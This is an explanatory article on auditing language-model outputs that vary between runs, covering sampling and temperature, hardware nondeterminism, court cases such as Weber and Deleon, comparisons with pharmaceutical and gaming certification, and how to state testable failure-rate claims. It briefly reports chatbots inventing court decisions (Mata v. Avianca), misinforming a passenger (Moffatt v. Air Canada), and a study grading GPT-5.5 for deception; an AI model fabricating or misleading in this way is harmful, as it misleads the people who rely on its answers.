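# Auditing AI systems that generate a new answer each time

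## Why a language model gives a different answer each time

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time. People use these models for homework, legal drafts and medical questions. Auditing such a system means checking its answers against a stated standard, such as containing no dangerous advice, and reporting how often they meet it. The model writes a new text for each request, so two people who type the same question usually get different answers. An auditor can therefore read only a sample, and must use it to draw conclusions about answers that nobody has seen yet. How well those conclusions hold depends partly on why the answers differ.

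### From a prompt to the next word

Language models process text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. A model's vocabulary often holds more than 100,000 tokens. Software cuts the prompt into tokens and turns each one into a list of numbers. The model uses multiplication and addition to combine these numbers with its weights, the billions of values fixed during training. It then produces one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A token with a higher score is more likely to come next.

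A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, a protocol for auditing models with repeated questions, gives the version that includes the temperature, a setting that controls how often less likely tokens appear:

$$p_\tau(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/\tau)}{\sum_{v'} \exp(z_{v'}/\tau)}$$

Here $z_v$ is the score of token $v$, $\tau$ is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1.

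Take the prompt "The best place to thaw a chicken is the", and suppose that only three words are possible: "fridge" with a score of 2, "microwave" with 1 and "counter" with 0. (Thawing a chicken on the counter lets bacteria grow, so "counter" is the bad answer.)

| Next word | Score | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fridge | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| microwave | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
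| counter | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

The scores are the same in every column. Changing only the temperature raises the chance of drawing the bad answer from about one in 60 to nearly one in five.

The computer then draws a word by generating a random number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a number below 0.665 gives "fridge", one between 0.665 and 0.910 gives "microwave", and anything higher gives "counter". A formula generates these random numbers from a starting value called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same series.

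Many services also trim the list of tokens before drawing one. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold $p$, then rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. With a threshold of 0.9 at temperature 1, "fridge" and "microwave" together reach 91.0%, so the software drops "counter" and rescales the other two words to 73.1% and 26.9%. The bad answer can no longer occur, although the model's weights and scores have not changed. An audit result therefore applies to the settings the auditor used.

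Once the software has drawn a token, it adds the token to the prompt and runs the whole calculation again for the next one. Each token depends on all the tokens before it, so one unusual draw early on can send the rest of the answer elsewhere. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{input}) = \prod_{t} p_\tau(x_t \mid \text{input}, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

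The *output distribution* is the set of all the answers that a system could give to one input, each with its probability. This set is usually enormous. Even if the top token had a probability of 99% at each of 200 positions, the answer made entirely of top tokens would appear only about 13% of the time. A *repeat* is a new draw from this distribution, using exactly the same input. A *paraphrase* is a different wording of the question that should receive the same answer in substance, such as "Where should I defrost a chicken?" Each paraphrase has its own output distribution.

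### Why temperature zero does not settle it

At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so software instead takes the highest-scoring token every time. This procedure is called greedy decoding. It involves no random draw, so repeated runs with the same prompt should give identical answers.

A language model often gives different answers to the same prompt. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports tests that repeated identical prompts on two small models. At temperature 0.7, almost every run produced a new text. At temperature 0, gpt-4o-mini still gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs and llama3.1-8b in about 9%.

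In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from Thinking Machines Lab, Horace He traced the cause of this variation. He asked Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, for 1,000 answers to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero, each 1,000 tokens long. He got 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

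The explanation starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of significant digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it adds from the left, it rounds 1004 to 1000, then adds the second 4 and rounds to 1000 again. If it adds from the right, it gets 8, then adds 1000 and rounds 1008 to 1010. A language model computes a vast number of sums like this, most of them much longer.

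The order of the calculations can change between two identical requests because a server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch determines how the software splits up its sums. The changes look random to a user, who cannot see how busy the server is. An auditor who tests when the server is quiet gets slightly different arithmetic from a customer who uses it when it is busy. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, instead point to the way graphics processors (GPUs) schedule many calculations in parallel. Thinking Machines Lab disputes that account because it ran the same large matrix multiplication on a GPU 1,000 times and got the same result to the last bit.

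These rounding differences are tiny and matter only where two tokens are almost equally likely. Yuan and colleagues give an example. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In another run of the same question, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%, and the two answers diverged at that word.

To measure the effect, they ran four open models with greedy decoding on 12 hardware set-ups, which covered two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. BF16 is a common 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three decimal digits. In this format, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model (a model that writes out long working before it answers) on AIME'24, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups. Its answers varied in length by about 9,000 tokens. In FP32, a 32-bit format with about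 seven digits, both variations disappeared.

The 9-point figure amounts to fewer than three problems, because AIME'24 has only 30. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. But the text of over 90% of the MATH500 answers diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. An average over many questions can therefore stay fairly steady even when few individual answers are repeated word for word. For researchers with the resources, Yuan and colleagues recommend a temperature above zero, several runs and error bars.

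### Making the output repeatable

Engineers can remove this variation by making the low-level GPU programs add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance. After Horace He rewrote the programs this way, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical, but generating answers took longer. A test job of 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the original programs, 55 seconds with the first rewritten version, and 42 seconds after he improved one component.

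In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) define inference (the running of a trained model) as deterministic if the same model, deployment configuration, prompt and initial state of the random sampler always produce the same scores, bit for bit, at every position in the output. They tested two versions of the deterministic mode in each of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving models. On Llama 3.1 8B, the scores matched in all 784 comparisons for three of the four versions. On Gemma 3 4B, they matched in only 209 to 447 of 784 comparisons for each of the four. A mismatch in the scores often leaves the words unchanged, but it breaks the guarantee. The researchers' own system, also called Vosti, comes with a formal proof, and its scores matched in every comparison on seven models.

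Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, note that batch-invariant programs can still give different results on different types of GPU. Their replacement for the model's main multiplications produced bit-for-bit identical results on three generations of Nvidia chips.

The slowdown from making output deterministic has been shrinking. In January 2026, *LLM-42* (2026) reported that a single request for deterministic output could cut the speed of a whole batch by 56%, and that operators mostly kept the technique for debugging. By August, *CoRun* (2026) reported repeatable output with 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant inference. Still, whoever runs the server has to turn on a deterministic mode, as *Detent* (2026) describes for vLLM and SGLang, and customers of a commercial service usually can't.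 OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes a seed setting but promises only "(mostly) deterministic" results. A seed fixes the random numbers, but if rounding shifts the boundary between two words, the same number can select a different word.

Customers can no longer choose the temperature for many leading models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists temperature and top-p as removed from the version of its programming interface dated October 21, 2026, which returns an error if a request includes them. According to a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, the company's reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings. DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts a temperature but ignores it. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) describes two calls to that model at a nominal temperature of zero. The final answers agreed, but the derivations differed, and the reasoning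 differed in length by about 13%.

Repeatable output is useful for investigating a complaint or rerunning a test, but it is a poor guide to what else the model might have written. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that greedy decoding hides the model's uncertainty without removing it. In the chicken example, an auditor who tests at temperature zero sees "fridge" every time and records no failures, while customers using the system at temperature 1 get "counter" in 9% of their answers.

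### What else differs between two users

Much of the variation that users see comes from differences in the model's input or in the system around it, not from random draws or rounding.

Most products put a system prompt, a block of instructions from the operator, before the user's question, and small changes to it can change the answer. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the system prompt. When their tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts that should have produced matching answers no longer did, which looked just like a hardware fault. Some chat products also have a memory that adds notes from a user's earlier conversations, so two customers with the same question send different inputs.

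Web retrieval adds search results to the prompt, and those results change by the hour. A service may search the web even when the customer hasn't asked it to. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) covers 200 fresh calls to each of five commercial services, one of which, Perplexity's sonar, searches the web by default. None of the five discloses its default sampling settings. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) warns programmers who leave the temperature unset that such defaults differ between providers and can change over time.

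The default for reasoning effort, which controls how much working a model writes before it answers, can also change between versions. According to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a request that does not specify the effort now runs at medium, where the previous version ran at high. If a customer's program did not specify the effort, changing only the model's name would switch the model and lower the effort at the same time.

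Anthropic documented that change, but other changes come without notice. Żatuchin lists batching, number formats, safety filters and the routing of requests among the things a provider can change without changing the version name. OpenAI labels its answers with a "system fingerprint", a code for the current combination of weights, infrastructure and configuration, and says the code changes when it updates the numerical configuration of its servers. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, asks researchers to record the provider, model, version, date and settings of their queries, because an unannounced update can otherwise make a result impossible to repeat.

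For these reasons, a model's name alone does not identify what an auditor has tested. The *system under test* is the model as audited, including its version, system prompt, settings, tools and interface. The same model in a homework app and in a hospital's chat window counts as two systems under test.

### Failure rate and confidence interval

The *failure rate* is the probability that an answer breaks the standard, over a stated set of questions. For a single question, it is the total probability of all unacceptable answers in the output distribution. For a set, it is the average over the questions, weighted if some matter more or come up more often. A failure rate of 8% over 100 equally weighted questions could mean that the system fails on each question 8% of the time, or that it always fails on eight of them and never on the rest.

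An auditor can't read a real system's failure rate directly from its output distribution, so they estimate it from a sample of answers. Suppose we ask the temperature-1 system the chicken question 100 times and it answers "counter" 8 times. The observed failure rate is 8%, while the true rate, from the table above, is 9.0%. A real auditor has no such table, and another 100 answers might easily contain 5 failures or 13.

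A *confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty as a range. For 8 failures in 100 independent answers, Wilson's method, a standard calculation, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15%. The 95% means that if many auditors each drew 100 new answers and used this method, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true failure rate. An auditor cannot tell whether a particular interval is one of those.

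The range also accounts only for chance variation from sampling, not for how the result might change with a differently worded question or a stricter *grader* (the person or model that decides whether an answer meets the standard). In tests of safety and of political ideology, Messing estimated that ignoring such choices made the usual standard errors, from which auditors compute the range, 53% to 70% smaller than they should have been. Asking more questions does not fix this, because the error from relying on a single wording or a single grader stays the same size.

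## What the review of textbooks, court filings and medicine leaflets takes for granted

Institutions were approving texts long before language models existed. Texas checks schoolbooks for factual errors, US federal courts require lawyers to sign their filings, and European regulators ask for evidence that patients can use the leaflet that comes with a medicine. In each case, the review assumes that the text is finished and will stay the same after approval.

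### Schoolbooks in Texas

The elected, 15-member Texas State Board of Education decides whether teaching materials are free from factual error and suitable for their subject and grade. The state's education department, the Texas Education Agency, reviews the materials each year against a scoring guide that the board has approved. According to the Texas State Board of Education's *June 23, 2026 Committee of the Full Board Item 1* (2026), publishers must guarantee that each copy they sell in the state contains no factual error and is at least as good as copies sold elsewhere in the country. The board can fine a publisher who knowingly breaks this guarantee.

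Publishers of the materials that the board adopted in November 2025 had to make all the changes listed in three reports, which covered required corrections, new content and editorial changes. The agency then checked whether they had done so. In June 2026 the board considered a motion on publishers who had missed some changes or introduced new errors while making them. It would require them to fix every error before the materials reached a classroom, and by July 31 at the latest, or risk a fine or removal from the approved list.

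This process can go badly wrong. After the board approved Bluebonnet Learning, a curriculum the agency had developed itself, the agency submitted roughly 4,200 corrections and changes. These addressed hundreds of copyright violations, formatting errors and typos, and teachers had also complained of missing pages and wrong answer keys. The Texas State Board of Education's *Minutes State Board of Education February 2026* (2026) record a vote of 9 to 6 to accept the changes. The board gave the agency 30 days to update the digital versions and told it to make identical changes in the next print run. The Texas Tribune (2026) put the cost of printing and shipping new books and disposing of the old ones at up to $8.4 million. It also reported after the vote that some board members wondered whether the state should change its review process.

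So reviewers can miss a lot even with every page in front of them. But each of these errors was on a particular page, where anyone could find it, and the agency could list and correct them all.

### Signatures on court filings

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11 makes the person who files a paper responsible for checking it. A lawyer must sign every pleading, written motion and similar paper, or the party must sign it if they have no lawyer. Whoever presents the paper to the court certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, it has no improper purpose, its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it, and its factual claims have evidence behind them or are likely to have it after further investigation.

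A court that finds a breach can punish the lawyer and, in most cases, the law firm. An opponent who wants a penalty must first send the motion to the other side, which then has 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing.

Rule 11 works just as well when a chatbot wrote the draft, because the text is fixed once a lawyer files it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm for relying on court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers had filed a specific text, and anyone could look up the cases it cited.

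### Leaflets in medicine boxes

Article 59(3) of the EU's Directive 2001/83/EC requires a medicine's package leaflet to reflect consultations with the kind of patients who will use it, so that it is legible, clear and easy to use. Article 61(1) requires the company to give the results to the regulator. The law does not prescribe a method, but an annex to the European Commission's *Guideline on the Readability of the Labelling and Package Leaflet* (2009) describes one.

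An interviewer sees each participant alone for at most 45 minutes and usually asks 12 to 15 questions. The company writes the expected answers beforehand and words the questions differently from the leaflet, so that participants can't succeed just by spotting the same words. Each participant has to find the information, explain it in their own words and describe what they would do. After a pilot with three to six people, the company revises the leaflet until it gets satisfactory results from a group of 10. It then tests the final version on 10 more.

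The leaflet passes if 90% of participants can find the requested information and 90% of those can show that they understand it. Together these give 81%, which the Commission turns into 16 people out of 20. At least 16 participants must answer each question correctly, though not necessarily the same 16 each time, and the company may not average the results across questions. Suppose all 20 participants correctly answer the same 14 of 15 questions, but only 12 correctly answer the other, about what to do after an overdose. The leaflet fails, even though 292 of the 300 answers (97%) are correct.

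This test already uses sampling, but it samples readers, and all 20 read the same text. The Commission wants them to handle a full mock-up, with the colours, style and paper of the leaflet the company will sell. In a presentation, Kim Sherwood, an assessor at Sweden's medicines regulator, likewise lists a "proper mockup" as an element of the test (Sherwood, in *User test*). If the company later makes significant changes to the leaflet, it should in principle consult patients again.

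These rules still apply. *Instructions on the readability and simplicity testing of the package leaflet* (2026), from HALMED, Croatia's medicines agency, refers companies to the 2009 guideline and Article 59(3). According to Europa Press' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica* (2026), the EU has just adopted a reform of its medicines law. The reform enters into force on December 23, 2026, but most of it will apply only from December 2028.

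### What happens when the text is new each time

A pupil in Texas gets the same textbook that the reviewers read, apart from any printing faults. Suppose that a school district is reviewing a homework assistant built on a language model, and its reviewers read the answers to 500 questions and find nothing wrong. A pupil later types one of those questions, word for word, and gets an answer that no reviewer has seen. If it is the question about thawing a chicken, and the model's temperature is set to 1, the reviewers probably read "fridge", but the pupil has a 9% chance of reading "counter". The district can still make sure that pupils use the same *system under test* as the reviewers, but that doesn't guarantee what the answers will contain.

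Reviewers could never read every answer the system might give. If the answer to a single question has 20 places where the model could plausibly go either of two ways, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible answers. At one minute each, a reviewer reading day and night would need two years. Reviewers can read the fixed parts of the system in full, such as the system prompt and the documents the assistant consults, but they can't tell from reading an instruction how often the model follows it.

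Correcting an AI system also differs from correcting a textbook, where seeing the right word on the page confirms the fix. Suppose a parent complains about the chicken advice, and the company adds a line on food safety to the system prompt, asks the question again and gets "fridge". It had a 91% chance of getting that answer even if the new line did nothing. If the line does cut the failure rate from 9% to 1%, and 20,000 pupils ask the question, about 200 of them will still read the bad answer, down from 1,800. The company can only describe the improvement as a lower failure rate, and it has to ask the question many times to measure that rate.

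The new line could also make other answers worse. The Texas board faced the same problem when publishers introduced errors while correcting their books, but anyone can compare two editions of a book line by line. The company has to sample new answers from both versions of a homework assistant to compare them.

A lawyer who signs a brief has had the chance to read it, but the operator of a chatbot has usually not read an answer before the customer does. A court or tribunal can still hold the operator liable for that answer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares, although Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him.

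Someone can therefore still be held liable for an answer afterwards, but nobody can honestly certify beforehand, as Rule 11 requires, that they have checked an answer the model has yet to write. An operator could have a person read and sign every answer, as a lawyer does with a draft, but this would be slow and expensive for a service with thousands of users. Otherwise, a person can only sign a statement about how often the system fails and how they measured it.

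### One question on three court computers

Two reviewers of a textbook read the same sentence, even if they disagree about whether it is wrong. In *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 New York case, a judge found that he could not rely on a chatbot to give the same answer each time.

The beneficiary of a family trust accused his aunt, the trustee, of breaching her duties by keeping a house in the Bahamas. His expert witness, Charles Ranson, estimated what the trust would have earned if she had sold the house and put the money in an index fund, and he used Microsoft Copilot to cross-check his calculations. At the hearing, Ranson could not remember what he had typed into Copilot, name its sources or explain how it arrives at an answer.

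The judge in *In re Weber* (Schopf, 2024) used a court computer to ask Copilot what $250,000 invested in the Vanguard Balanced Index Fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth at the end of January 2021. It returned $949,070.97, which did not match Ranson's figure. The same query on two more court computers returned $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. Schopf accepted that these differences were not large, but concluded that the fact that the answers varied at all put Copilot's reliability as a source of evidence in doubt.

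He had already rejected Ranson's calculations for other reasons, including that they started in 2004, more than three years before the trust owned the house. But he also held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they introduce it, and that such evidence should go through a Frye hearing, in which a New York court examines whether experts in the relevant field generally accept a method.

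The three sums lie within about 0.3% of one another, a gap that a difference of only 0.02 percentage points in the assumed annual return would produce over 16 years. The size of this gap is little evidence of whether any of the sums is right. Copilot could have returned the same sum to the cent on all three computers and been wrong each time, for instance because it used the wrong returns for the fund, and three slightly different sums could all be close enough for the purpose. To check the sums, someone would have to calculate the value from the fund's published returns and decide how large an error is acceptable.

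Ranson's lost prompt was arguably a bigger problem than the variation. If he had kept it, along with the date and the version of Copilot, the other side could have asked the same question 100 times and seen how much the answers varied. Without it, they could not tell which output distribution his figure came from. Goldman, in *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, sees no need for a special rule about AI. An expert who calculates returns in a spreadsheet probably has to hand over the spreadsheet so that the other side can check the assumptions, and he thinks the same duty covers an expert's queries to a chatbot.

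### Thirty answers about two words

Five weeks before the *Weber* decision, Judge Kevin Newsom of the federal appeals court in Atlanta noticed the same behaviour and reached a much more favourable conclusion. In *United States v. Deleon* (2024), a robber had pointed a gun at a cashier. Sentencing guidelines call for a harsher sentence if a robber "physically restrained" someone, and earlier decisions obliged the court to apply that provision. Newsom examined the phrase's ordinary meaning in a concurring opinion.

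Newsom knew of no reputable dictionary that defined the whole phrase. Judge Robin Rosenbaum, in a separate concurrence, looked up the two words and combined their definitions. Newsom agreed with her result but also asked ChatGPT and Claude. When he asked Claude again, the answer was slightly different, which unsettled him because a printed dictionary gives the same definition every time.

Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same question ten times each, in a new chat every time, and published the answers in an appendix. The answers varied in length and in the examples they gave. ChatGPT and Claude mentioned "physical force", "physical means" or "physical barriers" in every answer. Gemini did not always use these terms, but it gave examples of the same idea, such as holding and tying. Newsom called this shared content a "common core". In all the answers, the phrase required tangible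 force, applied through bodily contact or some object. He argued that people in the street would also choose different words, and that what their answers had in common would be the ordinary meaning.

The two judges reacted differently partly because one had asked about a sum of money, which has one correct value, and the other had asked about the meaning of a phrase, which can be explained well in many ways. An auditor therefore has to decide which differences are failures before counting them.

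Newsom's experiment is also much closer to an audit than Schopf's. He reported his exact question, the models, the date and the answers, so a reader who disagrees with his interpretation can point to the evidence. He noted that he asked Claude the second question in the same chat as the first, which may have influenced the answer. The second question was not a true repeat, because the earlier exchange was part of the input.

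Newsom described the experiment as "not perfectly scientific", and it supports less than his survey comparison suggests. A model that departed from the common core in one answer out of ten would still produce ten answers that all matched it about 35% of the time. Thirty answers from three models are also not equivalent to answers from 30 people. Asking Claude another thousand times would measure its consistency more precisely, but would not add another speaker of English. All 30 answers were to one wording of the question. Newsom pointed out that other researchers ask models to apply a phrase to the facts of a case, and a question such as "Did the robber physically restrain the cashier?" might well have divided the models more.

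### Making the answers stand still

An operator could try to avoid these difficulties by stopping the answers from changing. The most thorough way is to use a library of approved answers. Staff might write 500 answers for reviewers to approve, and the software would only choose which one to show. This brings back nearly everything the older forms of review depend on, because reviewers can read the whole library, a correction stays in place, and someone can sign each answer.

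But the software can still select the wrong answer. A parent might type "I left the chicken out to thaw last night, can I cook it?" and receive the approved answer to a different question, "The best place to thaw a chicken is the fridge." That answer is true, but it doesn't tell the parent to throw the chicken away. An auditor still has to sample questions, although grading is much easier with only 500 possible answers. The operator also gives up the main attraction of a language model, its ability to respond to questions that nobody foresaw.

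Caching, a cheaper option, stores the first answer to a question and shows it to everyone who later sends exactly the same input. (The prompt caching that many AI companies offer is different. It saves some of the calculations on the prompt, but the model still writes a new answer.) The stored answer may be a bad one. In the chicken example, there is a 9% chance that it is "counter", and then every customer who uses that wording gets dangerous advice until someone notices and deletes it. If reviewers read the stored answers before customers see them, the operator has in effect built an answer library.

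Some caches also match questions that are only similar in meaning. This covers more wordings, but it can return the wrong answer when a small difference matters. For example, it is safe to refreeze a chicken that you thawed in the fridge, but not one that spent the night on the counter, and a cache could easily treat questions about the two as the same.

Deterministic decoding makes the output repeatable. It would have been useful in *Weber* if Ranson had saved his prompt and Copilot had worked from the same information each time, because both sides could then have reproduced his figure.

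Even if a system is deterministic, reviewers see only its answers to the questions they have asked. Suppose that 1,000 customers ask about thawing a chicken, each in different words. A deterministic system always answers 910 of these wordings correctly and the other 90 incorrectly, so its failure rate over the set is still 9%. An auditor who asks one of the wordings 1,000 times gets 1,000 identical answers and reports a failure rate of either 0% or 100%.

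Auditors can't test every possible wording. A question with ten places where people might choose among three expressions has 59,049 versions, and typing errors add more. Earlier messages in the chat also change the input. If the system is deterministic, though, auditors don't need to repeat tests, so they can use every test on a new question or wording.

### Tablets and slot machines

Regulators have long experience of certifying things that nobody can inspect in full. To measure how much of a drug a tablet contains, a laboratory usually has to destroy it, so a manufacturer can't test every tablet in a batch. The US, European and Japanese pharmacopoeias, the official books of standards for medicines, share a test called uniformity of dosage units. The laboratory measures 10 tablets, expresses the content of each as a percentage of the amount on the label, and calculates an acceptance value:

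$$AV = |M - \bar{x}| + 2.4\,s$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average content and $s$ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the tablets differ. For most products, $M$ equals the average if that lies between 98.5% and 101.5%, and otherwise equals the closer limit. The tablets pass if the acceptance value is 15 or less. If it is higher, the laboratory tests another 20 and recalculates with a multiplier of 2.0 instead of 2.4. No tablet's content may then differ from $M$ by more than 25%.

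Tablets with an average of 97% and a standard deviation of 4 points have an acceptance value of 1.5 + 9.6 = 11.1, which is a pass. Tablets with a perfect average of 100% and a standard deviation of 7 points have an acceptance value of 16.8, so they do not pass the first stage. Patients take one tablet at a time, so a good average doesn't help someone whose tablet contains far too much of the drug. Likewise, a good average doesn't help someone who asks a chatbot for medical advice and reads only one answer, if that answer is wrong.

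The US Pharmacopeia's general notices confine the test result to the tablets the laboratory tested, so the test alone does not certify the batch. To release a batch, a manufacturer in the United States also needs a written sampling plan with suitable statistical criteria and must follow detailed manufacturing rules. The manufacturer's confidence in the untested tablets comes partly from knowing that they went through the same process as the tested ones.

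Asking the same question repeatedly is much like sampling tablets from a well-mixed batch, because each answer is a draw from the same output distribution as long as the system stays the same. The comparison fits different questions less well. The whole batch exists when the laboratory takes its sample, but an auditor cannot yet sample from all the questions that customers will ask next month. The auditor can use a substitute, such as a random sample of questions from last month's records, and the result then applies to customers who ask similar things.

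Slot machines are an even closer comparison, because chance is part of the product. Under Regulation 14.040 of the Nevada Gaming Commission, a machine's theoretical payback must be at least 75% of the money players bet. Its random selection must also pass a chi-squared test, which compares how often each result occurs with how often it should.

Suppose a simple gambling machine costs $1 to play and pays out $9 in one play out of ten on average. Its theoretical payout is 90%. Over 10,000 plays, the actual payout will be between about 85% and 95% in 95% of trials, so a result of 80% would be a good reason to open the machine. Inspectors can also compare a digital fingerprint of the casino's software with that of the approved version.

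A slot machine's approval describes the long-run behaviour of one version of the machine, so a gambler who loses ten times in a row has not proved it wrong. A claim about a chatbot's failure rate has the same form but is much harder to establish. Anyone can count the dollars a slot machine pays out, but an answer needs a *grader* to judge it. Chatbot users also write their own inputs, and some of them try to find one that makes it fail, whereas slot machine players all press the same button. Finally, the laboratory can calculate a slot machine's theoretical payout from its design and use test plays only to confirm it. Nobody can do this calculation for a language model, so the auditor has to estimate the failure rate from a sample of its answers.

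## Stating the claim to be certified

Suppose a company tells a school district that its homework assistant is safe. An auditor can't test that claim because it is too vague. The company might mean the underlying model, or the whole product with its system prompt and filters. It might mean that the assistant won't give bad advice about cooking chicken, or only that it won't give instructions for making weapons. The company also hasn't said whether the claim covers only ordinary use, such as help with fractions, or also the few pupils who will try to make the assistant misbehave. Nor has it said how often the assistant may fail and still count as safe.

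Before testing, the auditor has to specify four things: the system under test, the population of questions (all the questions the claim covers, and how often each comes up), the standard an answer must meet, and the quantity to report. The claim might read, "Version 3.2 of the assistant, with the system prompt and settings of November 2, breaks the district's food-safety rules in at most 1% of its answers to the cooking questions that pupils sent in October." This claim is much narrower than "the assistant is safe," but a test could show that it is false.

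Much of what companies write about their models has to be broken into specific claims before anyone can test it. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) presents a tool that splits a model's documentation into statements about one behaviour each, then picks out those that someone could test by sending prompts. *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for measuring business AI systems, divides the system being tested into eight components and treats it as unidentified until the tester has specified them.

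"Honest" is no easier to test than "safe". Fogliato, Palia and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) point out in *ASSERT* that deception might mean stating a falsehood, creating a misleading impression or misrepresenting what the system can do. They wrote a detailed definition and tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 against it. xAI's Grok-4.3 played the user in 120 six-turn conversations. GPT-5.5 also served as the grader, and judged that 82% of the conversations met the standard. New conversations from the same scenarios gave results between 82% and 87%, so the researchers treated differences within that range as noise.

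They then changed one choice at a time. With GPT-5.5 playing the user, the figure rose above 90%. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 graded the original conversations, the figure was 80%, and when Grok-4.3 graded them, it was 95%. The figure also rose above 90% when they told the GPT-5.5 grader to count a violation only on unambiguous evidence, and fell to about 80% when they told the grader to accept any plausible evidence.

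The choice of grader changed which model scored highest. As the grader, GPT-5.5 passed 82% of its own conversations, 64% of Opus 4.7's and 50% of Grok-4.3's. Opus 4.7 passed 97% of its own and 80% of GPT-5.5's. A certificate that GPT-5.5 is "82% honest" would mean very little unless it also included the definition of honesty, the grader and the grader's instructions.

### Three claims about failure

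Even with a fixed system, population and standard, "it rarely fails" could mean several things. Let $w(q)$ be the share of requests that ask question $q$, and $f(q)$ the failure rate on that question. The company could promise a low average failure rate, $F$:

$$F = \sum_q w(q)\, f(q) \le a$$

Or it could promise a limit that holds for each question separately:

$$f(q) \le b \quad \text{for every question } q$$

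Or it could promise that a failure is unlikely to happen at all during a stated volume of use. If $n$ requests arrive independently from the population, the chance that every answer is acceptable is $(1-F)^n$, so the promise is:

$$1 - (1-F)^n \le c$$

Two hypothetical homework assistants answer questions from a population of 100 equally common questions. System A always fails on the question about thawing a chicken and never fails on the other 99. System B fails on each question 1% of the time.

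| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 1% | 1% |
| Failure rate on the worst question | 100% | 1% |
| Chance of at least one failure in 100 requests | 63% | 63% |

Both systems satisfy a claim that the average failure rate is at most 1%. If the company also promises that no question fails more than 5% of the time, System B meets that limit but System A does not, because it fails the question about chicken every time. A pupil who doubts System A's advice on chicken and asks again will get the same bad advice. If System B gives bad advice, asking again will almost certainly produce a correct answer.

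An auditor who asks each question once may not notice the difference. System A fails exactly once in such a test, and System B does too about 37% of the time. When that happens, the auditor can tell which system they have only by asking the failed question again.

European regulators set a separate limit for each question about a medicine leaflet, but a leaflet test has only about 15 questions, and a chatbot may receive millions. If one question in a million always fails, a random sample of 1,000 will almost never include it. A weaker promise is more realistic to test:

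$$\Pr_{q \sim w}\big[f(q) > b\big] \le g$$

This limits the share of requests that concern bad questions. With $b$ at 5% and $g$ at 0.1%, at most one request in 1,000 may concern a question on which the system fails more than 5% of the time. The auditor can draw questions at random, but needs several answers to each.

The promise about a volume of use is much harder to keep than it looks. If 20,000 pupils each send one question and the average failure rate is one in 100,000, the chance that at least one pupil gets a bad answer is still 18%. To get that chance below 1%, the company needs a failure rate of about one in two million, which is far too low to measure directly in a test of ordinary size.

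That calculation also assumes the requests are independent, but pupils in the same class often ask about the same homework. Suppose 30 pupils use System A. If each picks a question at random, there is a 26% chance that at least one of them gets the bad answer. If their teacher picks one question at random for the whole class, the chance is only 1%, but then all 30 get it. The expected number of bad answers is 0.3 either way. A school might prefer one pattern to the other, so a claim about a volume of use should describe how the requests arrive.

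### Choosing the population of questions

The choice of test questions can change an average more than any improvement to the model. Suppose an assistant fails on 0.1% of ordinary requests and 40% of hostile ones, and 1% of real requests are hostile. Its failure rate in use is about 0.5%, but on a test set that is half hostile it is about 20%. Both figures are correct, and a company could quote whichever suited it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives test designers a checklist, under which they should justify why their scenarios represent real use, or admit the limitation if the scenarios are artificial. They should also acknowledge that a model's score does not establish the safety of a whole system.

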